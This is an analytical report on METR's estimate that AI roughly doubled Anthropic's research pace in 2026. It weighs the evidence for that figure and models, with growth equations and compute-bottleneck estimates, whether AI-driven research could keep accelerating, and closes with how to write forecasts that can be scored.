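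The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports both accounts, and both may be accurate, since people in different parts of a company see different causes.

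Almost all of the speedup came from AI assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The speedup is therefore much stronger evidence for a feedback loop in which people still choose the direction of research than for one that runs without them.

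### What 80 percent of a doubling means

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the difference between the old pace and the new one, not that AI does 80 percent of Anthropic's research. There are two reasonable ways to turn this share into a speedup.

The simpler way to divide the speedup between AI and other causes is by addition. If the pace rises from 1 to 2, the increase is 1. AI supplies 0.8 of that increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8, and the other causes alone to 1.2.

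But causes of faster research often multiply each other. If a company has more researchers and each of them works faster, the second change applies to the new staff as well as the old. Multiplying 1.8 by 1.2 gives 2.16, which is too much. To make the parts multiply to exactly 2, we can give AI 80 percent of the exponent:

2^0.8 × 2^0.2 = 1.74 × 1.15 = 2

By this calculation, AI's help multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The table shows the results of both methods for METR's benchmark estimate and for the range METR considered plausible.

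| Total speedup | AI's part, by addition | AI's part, by multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty in the total. The 80 percent figure is also uncertain. If AI accounted for only half of a doubling, its part would be a 1.5-fold speedup by addition and a 1.41-fold speedup by multiplication.

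METR thinks AI's share of the speedup grew during the year. Suppose AI supplied 30 percent of a doubling in late 2025 and 80 percent of one in October 2026. The other causes would then have multiplied the pace by 1.62 at first and by only 1.15 a year later, so they must have weakened as AI's help grew. If they had kept their strength, Anthropic would have reached about 2.8 times its old pace.

Other causes could well fade in this way. A company that is catching up slows down when it reaches the front, and a new training method gives smaller gains once researchers have used its easiest applications. But it would be something of a coincidence if AI's help grew just fast enough to offset the decline in these other causes. The pace may instead have been rising all year. METR lists signs of recent increases in some growth rates among the reasons it may have underestimated the speedup.

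### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the assessment. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Readers can therefore be fairly sure that the conclusion is METR's own, but they cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

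METR could not settle the question even with full access. It says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence would let other experts try, but they might not agree either.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. McCandlish also promised a report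 with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

This defense is reasonable, but it makes the cause of the speedup harder to identify. A roadmap helps rivals only if they can copy what is on it. The hidden details may describe better ways of using AI in research, which would support METR's estimate, or better training methods that people invented, which would not.

Anthropic might have wanted to appear fast, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but its earlier statements were cautious about the speedup. In August, its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

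METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

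METR disclosed its conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyze data. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period but declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access. But Zvi points out that METR's team had not expected a large speedup, so its members were not just confirming what they already believed.

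### Could the comparison be misleading?

METR's lower estimate of the speedup, which includes other companies' models, is 1.4. If Anthropic's catching up with those companies explains the whole gap between 1.4 and 1.9, it multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.36 (1.9 / 1.4). That is nearly half of the speedup when causes are treated as factors that multiply. AI could not then account for 80 percent of the year's speedup, unless AI was the reason Anthropic caught up.

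Catching up explains less of the speedup if rivals' tuning to benchmarks made Anthropic look further behind than it was. METR's 80 percent figure also refers to the pace in October 2026, when Anthropic had less catching up left to do than a year earlier.

The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which METR lists as a reason it might have overestimated the speedup. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25 percent higher than METR measured for those years, the multiplier falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

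This matters for a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. However, METR compared the recent pace with the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the fastest sustained rate may have been higher. Progress at twice METR's baseline might therefore fall short of the policy's threshold.

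METR's estimate for Anthropic also may not apply to the whole field. If good AI models were enough to double the pace of research, other companies with similar models should have sped up too. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, yet OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress in November. Anthropic may use its AI better, or the two companies may measure progress differently, and researchers have not yet compared them on the same index.

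Finally, AI's help could be largest on the easily checked tasks that make up most of the AECI, because researchers can use agents to build thousands of automatically graded exercises and train the next model on them. But METR also saw evidence that the AECI had sometimes understated the growth of models' real-world effects, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

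AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra gives a rough three-step calculation.

The first step separates software from hardware. A company's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and because its researchers find ways to get more from the same computing power. Anthropic has sometimes called the second kind of improvement a "compute multiplier". If a fraction f of normal progress comes from software, and software now improves m times as fast, then

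overall pace = f × m + (1 − f)

For the overall pace to reach 2, m must be 3 if software normally supplies half of progress, or 2.5 if it supplies two thirds. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the total speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step accounts for the need to run experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI that writes code faster does not give them more chips. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments are about equally important, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of the work done. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work.

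In the third step, Cotra considers what happens after months of faster progress. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. The number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, which is too slow to make up the difference. AI's help must therefore keep growing to maintain the higher pace. Cotra guesses that this now requires researchers at Anthropic to be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI. Making each researcher ten times as fast is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, because the larger group would have to coordinate.

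These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If experiments mattered twice as much as researchers' work, the square root would become a cube root, and a threefold increase in software progress would take 27 times as much work instead of nine. If AI also helped researchers choose better experiments, each chip would contribute more to progress and the required increase in work would be smaller.

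The calculation also works in reverse. The next table leaves out Cotra's third step and shows the overall pace that several estimates of researchers' speed would imply.

| Increase in researchers' speed | Overall pace if software is half of progress | Overall pace if software is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 4 times | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 6 times | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| 12 times | 2.23 | 2.64 |

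The two lower figures come from a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calculated that a true fourfold increase in productivity would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, slightly more than in the table. Redwood's own guess was 1.55 times, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The two higher figures come from later polls of Anthropic's staff.

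If Redwood was right about the spring, AI was adding perhaps 12 to 16 percent to Anthropic's pace at that time, and most of any speedup up to then must have had other causes. That agrees with METR's account of late 2025, but it means AI's contribution grew very quickly between the spring and October.

### Was it people and money?

Hiring more researchers could in principle have the same effect as making each one faster. On Cotra's figures, however, Anthropic would have needed several times as many researchers as its usual growth provided, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have produced this speedup. The researcher who named hiring as the biggest factor may still be partly right, particularly if Anthropic hired a few people with rare skills or knowledge of rivals' methods, whose effect would not show up in headcount.

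Money is harder to rule out, because it pays for experiments. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eight times a year. That looks like a sharp acceleration in the money available for research, at the right time to help explain the speedup.

The growth rate of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose mostly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster even though neither company had sped up much. Anthropic's own revenue was already growing extremely fast before October 2025, so that growth better explains why progress was fast than why it accelerated. Revenue is only a rough guide to research spending, because investors also supply money and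 a company can shift chips from customers to researchers.

Revenue also creates a feedback loop in AI progress that does not require AI to do any research. Better models bring in more customers, whose payments buy more chips, which help people build better models. This loop could produce a lasting speedup that would look the same on a chart of benchmark scores as one caused by AI doing research.

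### What Anthropic's staff and its AI do

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, records who does each part of the company's research. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area.

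The rise is steep, and its timing fits METR's view that AI's share of the speedup grew during 2026. But AI's share of the work doesn't directly measure its contribution to progress. The following estimates assume that the percentages refer to the time people would have needed without AI. If the tasks that Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, researchers would finish their work in 74 percent of the old time, a speedup of 1.35 times. If AI also halved the time for the tasks on which it collaborates, which make up about 64 percent of the total, the speedup would be 2.4 times.

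A company can also raise its score on such an index without speeding up progress, for example by giving AI many easy tasks that researchers would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic has encouraged other companies to publish similar figures, but acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform in August. Like OpenAI's agent workdays, this figure measures effort and is only weak evidence of results.

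In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Cotra calculated a similar tenfold increase and calls the agreement surprisingly good. But the calculation could easily have given 5 or 25 with other reasonable assumptions, so the agreement is weak support for either the poll figure or Cotra's.

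The automation index makes the poll's figure of 12 hard to accept as a measure of speed. In August, up to a tenth of the work still had less than collaborative help from AI. If a full tenth took as long as before, researchers could be at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. The index is two months older than the poll, but the other 90 percent is unlikely to have come to take almost no time in those two months.

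Employees may have estimated how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI, which gives a much larger gain than the increase in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, a speedup of about 40 times. Without AI, the researcher would probably have drawn a simple graph instead, and the better chart may have added very little to the research.

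Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees answered them with little effort, by voting with emoji. METR (2026) had already criticized a more formal staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Such judgments can be wrong. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

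The change between polls may be more informative than the level. If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out and the doubling since Mythos 5 is real. But different people may answer each poll, and the first users of a new internal model may be the most enthusiastic.

### Inferring uplift from code

Code output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that it was merging about eight times as much code into its software as before, and Thomas Kwa of METR used that report to draw a conclusion about how much AI raises researchers' productivity. His argument depends on how coding relates to the rest of research.

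A researcher might spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as reading results and planning. If every project needs both in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding would only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold increase in code would mean that the other work had also become at least four times as fast. On this assumption, AI must be helping with much more than coding.

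The ratio of code to other work may have changed instead, since people write more code for each idea when it takes less effort. If extra code can partly substitute for other work, then under the square-root rule from Cotra's calculation, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 2.8 times the output. If the extra code is mostly for things that hardly matter, the gain is close to zero. One contributor to the discussion of Kwa's post described a workplace where people could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

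Kwa presents the conclusion as personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree. The eightfold increase is good evidence that Anthropic works very differently now, but it is compatible with almost any effect on the pace of research.

METR's NanoGPT experiment measured results directly, and even the best AI models achieved a smaller speedup than METR estimated people would have for the same money. But the models worked alone and were older than Anthropic's unreleased ones. The experiment is evidence that AI was still an expensive substitute for researchers in mid-2026, but it didn't measure how much faster a good researcher can work with AI's help.

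## Whether faster AI research would keep accelerating

AI can double the pace of a company's research without starting an intelligence explosion. Cotra's calculation already allowed for ideas getting harder to find and experiments needing chips. The pace keeps rising only if each improvement adds research capacity faster than the work gets harder.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a laboratory where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take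 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If each doubling kept taking three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up in the second because the number of AI researchers doubles each time, while the number of papers needed grows by only 50%.

### The growth equation

Economists describe this process with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity in the whole economy:

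dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here A is the level of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and R is research effort. The number β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work.

The condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

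1. Divide both sides by A to get the growth rate of the software, which is A^(−β) × R^λ.
2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers. R is then proportional to A.
3. Replace R with A. The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles.

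The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. The software starts at level 1.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Level after 1 year | Level after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| 1 | The same | 4 | 16 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 4.5 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 5.8 | No limit |

When r is 2, β is 0.5, so the growth rate is proportional to the square root of A. Each doubling of A makes growth 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. The doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months and so on, and A reaches infinity in the equation after about 20 months. Real software would run into physical limits first, which would lower r. When r is 0.5, β is 2 and the growth rate is proportional to 1/A, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

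A year of very fast progress would not show that r is above 1. Forethought considers a case where software takes one month to double when AI takes over the research. Even if r is 0.7, the software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows.

### Estimates of the returns to research

No company has handed all its research to AI, so researchers estimate r from periods when people did the work. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software doubled every 8 months while research effort doubled every 12, r would be 1.5.

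This shortcut can be badly wrong. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried it on the chess program Stockfish, using 255 measurements of its playing strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to the same data gave an r of 0.83. The shortcut requires steady growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network.

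For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only a rate of progress averaged over several years. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

The table also includes two estimates for language models from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli calculated the estimate for running models and took the estimate for training them from earlier work. Each range covers either 90 or 95 percent of the probability.

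| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but five of the seven ranges span 1. The highest estimate also has some of the weakest data. A study of logic solvers found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Hardware efficiency traditionally doubles every two years, so the estimate is based on the assumption that the solvers' efficiency did too.

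Forethought concluded that r is probably above 1, and Tadepalli gives Forethought's range as 1 to 4. Forethought put the most weight on language models and estimated that their efficiency was doubling about every six months. It also argued that efficiency leaves out the most valuable part of progress, because new abilities have increased AI's usefulness more than lower costs have. Counting new abilities would raise r, but nobody has a good way to convert them into a number of doublings.

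Tadepalli measured how efficiently models run, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. This efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an r barely above 1. With λ at 1, the range around that estimate means each doubling could take from 0.66 to 2.3 times as long as the last.

The 2.5-fold figure combines four estimates that range from about 9 percent a year to 3.2-fold. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without individual improvements. Most of the gains they found between 2012 and 2023 appeared only in larger training runs. If their result holds for today's models, software progress depends heavily on adding chips. With a fixed number of chips, r could then be as low as 0.1, which would rule out an explosion driven by software alone.

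The measures of research effort are also flawed. A company's headcount includes people who do no research and leaves out researchers at universities and in other fields who contribute ideas. The most serious omission is computing power, because researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. If those chips produced part of the progress, dividing progress by staff growth alone makes r too high.

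### When chips limit experiments

More thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, or try an idea on a small model first. But if an idea has to work in a very large model, researchers eventually have to train one to test it.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. The table shows the gain in research output when a company adds research labor but no chips, assuming labor and chips are equally important at the start.

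| Increase in labor | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double output. If the company had a thousand times as many researchers, most of them would be waiting for chips.

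In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how σ changes the condition for an explosion on a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labor's share of research has to exceed 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labor's share of research is also a third, r has to exceed 3, and only the estimate for logic solvers is that high. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

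They then tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. The companies did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that a 1 percent change in relative prices went with a 2.58 percent change in computing power per employee.

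But the models also got much larger, so an experiment of a useful size needed more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu's other calculation counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

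The same 27 yearly company records thus support opposite conclusions. The authors had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption determines how many experiments each company could run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with experiments taking 90 percent of its research computing power and final training runs 10 percent.

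The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a good test of an idea. If a test only has to reach a fixed level of performance, better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs, so the same chips can run more tests every year. Forethought relies on this effect when it argues that a company could work around the bottleneck. But better algorithms don't increase the number of tests if each one has to use a fixed fraction of the computing power that trains the latest model.

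Software progress could also speed up a great deal before reaching a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83, so labor and chips are complements. Unlimited AI labor could still make software progress about 30 times as fast before the shortage of chips prevented further gains. This acceleration would be temporary but far larger than any recorded so far.

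### When people still do some of the work

Steps that AI can't do limit the speedup in much the same way. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 for writing code, 30 for running experiments, 20 for analyzing results and 10 for deciding what to test. Suppose also that AI speeds up every step except deciding what to test.

| AI's speed on the other 90 days of work | Length of project | Overall speedup |
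|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Instant | 10 days | 10 times |

Increasing AI's speedup from 10-fold to 100-fold less than doubles the overall speed of research. Halving the time people spend making decisions raises the maximum overall speedup from 10-fold to 20-fold. AI could do that by making some of the decisions or helping people make them. A company could also hire more people who are good at making them, or replace some decisions with cheap automated trials if it has enough chips.

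The cap of 10 follows from assuming that every project needs all the steps in fixed proportions. Tadepalli allows more work on one step to make up partly for less on another. With the paper's central value for this substitution, the tenth of the work left to people would cap research output at about 370 times its old level instead of 10. Tadepalli's range of values includes fixed proportions, so the cap is very uncertain.

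The growth equation treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model corrects this flaw by separating AI's efficiency, or how much work it does per chip, from its capability, or the share of research tasks it can do at all.

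Acceleration on a fixed number of chips requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the tasks it can already do, but the tasks left to people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, a company with enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers can still run only 1,000, and they have to cover more kinds of work.

Tadepalli combined METR's time horizons with the lengths of its tasks to estimate how fast people's share of the work is shrinking. By this calculation, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. After removing the horizon growth that came from more training compute, Tadepalli put the returns for capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Like r, this number has to exceed 1. The returns for efficiency are 1.07, as shown in the table of estimates.

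Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible input values. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 percent, only the capability condition failed in 7 percent, and both failed in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

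The capability estimate is probably too high. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, but choosing a promising experiment may take a person an hour and still be beyond an AI that can complete day-long coding tasks. OpenAI's agents were still unreliable on short research tasks in October 2026. But the model gives little weight to AI with better judgment than the best researchers, which is prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

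### Fifteen percent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, wrote the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms that a company could measure. They multiply three numbers:

- how much software improves when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, even with no growth in staff or chips.

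They set the first number at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. For the third, they estimated from Epoch AI's data that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. Those 4.5 points therefore have to at least double research effort, which is roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

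The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Claude Mythos Preview. If the gain from AI rose from zero to fourfold over those 16 points, productivity grew about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Under Cotra's square-root rule, even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would only double the speed of research, which is about 4 percent per point.

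This is evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in the first half of 2026, but the threshold could easily be wrong. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate listed in the paper has it, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent figure but still above 4 percent. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

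The gain per point is also probably rising. Taken at face value, the doubling since Mythos 5 in Anthropic's October staff polls amounts to a gain of more than 15 percent per point if the two models are less than about five points apart. This evidence is weak and shows at most that the question was open again by the autumn.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration can end. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and making it free cuts the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed.

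AI is likely to help most where it can test ideas cheaply. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model. They expect less progress in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. AI could therefore speed up the parts of AI research that are easy to check, while the rest continue at nearly their old pace.

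In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found none of the evidence for a bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What each case predicts through 2028

Staff and chips will probably keep growing over the next two years, so progress can stay fast even if r is below 1. The cases differ more clearly in what limits the pace:

| Case | Pace of progress | Sign to look for |
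|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Keeps rising | The rise continues when growth in staff and chips slows |
| Ideas get harder too quickly | Levels off or falls | Research effort grows much faster than software efficiency |
| Too few chips for experiments | Follows the supply of chips | More AI researchers add little, while more chips add a lot |
| People still do key steps | Levels off, then jumps when AI takes over a step | Researchers spend almost all their time on a few tasks |
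| Gains only in checkable work | Rises on checkable tasks only | Open-ended work improves at its old pace |

One year of data may not be enough to tell whether progress would keep accelerating. After a year, the level of software in the growth equation is 3.6 if r is 0.8 and 4.5 if r is 1.25, a difference of about a quarter. Current measurements of software efficiency are far less precise than that. After two years the levels are 9.5 and 38, and even rough measurements could distinguish them. A bottleneck may also take a while to appear, since METR foresaw none at Anthropic for the next 12 months.

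Companies already have much of the data that would help show whether faster AI research would keep accelerating. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track the number of researchers, how those researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided among uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. If researchers' time shifts almost entirely to choosing and checking experiments, human judgment is probably the bottleneck. A rising capital share is harder to interpret, because a company might buy chips to replace researchers or because its researchers don't have enough chips. Some of these numbers are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals.

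Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how research spending divides among people, data and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To find out whether chips are a bottleneck, they suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and computing power. Since that experiment would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

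Doubling is probably too small a change for that survey. If labor and chips are equally important, twice the researchers would multiply output by 1.33 when σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 when σ is 2. Few managers could estimate output accurately enough to tell those apart. Ten times the researchers would multiply output by 1.8 and 4.3 respectively, but managers would have to imagine a company very different from their own. A company could partly test this by giving some teams ten times as many AI agents, with no extra chips for experiments, and comparing their results with other teams'.

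## Writing and scoring forecasts of acceleration

Only AI companies can run experiments like that, but anyone can write down a forecast and check it later. "AI progress will accelerate in 2027" is useless for this purpose, because its author could call almost any outcome a success. A forecast that other people can score has to state:

1. the measure of progress and its version
2. which models count, including whether unreleased ones do
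3. the earlier period that serves as the baseline
4. the threshold
5. the date, and what happens if the measure has stopped working by then

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast lacks most of these. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". Two people could look at the same model in March 2027 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

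Even a precise measure may stop working before a forecast can be scored. After METR published version 1.1 of its data, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing budgets. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure, so version 1.1 can no longer show whether the prediction was right.

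### Two existing questions

casens (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. The median answer was 42 months in November 2024, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in mid-2026. Forecasters disagreed widely. In November 2024, they gave about a 2 percent chance to a gap of less than a day and an 11 percent chance to a gap of more than 50 years.

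The falling median may reflect growing belief in an intelligence explosion, but a later starting point could also lower it. The count of months can't begin until an AI masters *Montezuma's Revenge*, the last condition for weakly general AI. If companies ignore the game for another year and nothing else changes, the gap shrinks by a year even though the pace of progress stays the same. The gap also depends on the end point. In October 2025, forecasters expected a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, about ten months sooner than the first superintelligent AI. The question also stays open until 2150, so a forecaster who is badly wrong may never get a score.

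METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a more exact question that METR wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Will effective compute grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024? Effective compute combines bigger training runs with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow a millionfold over six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

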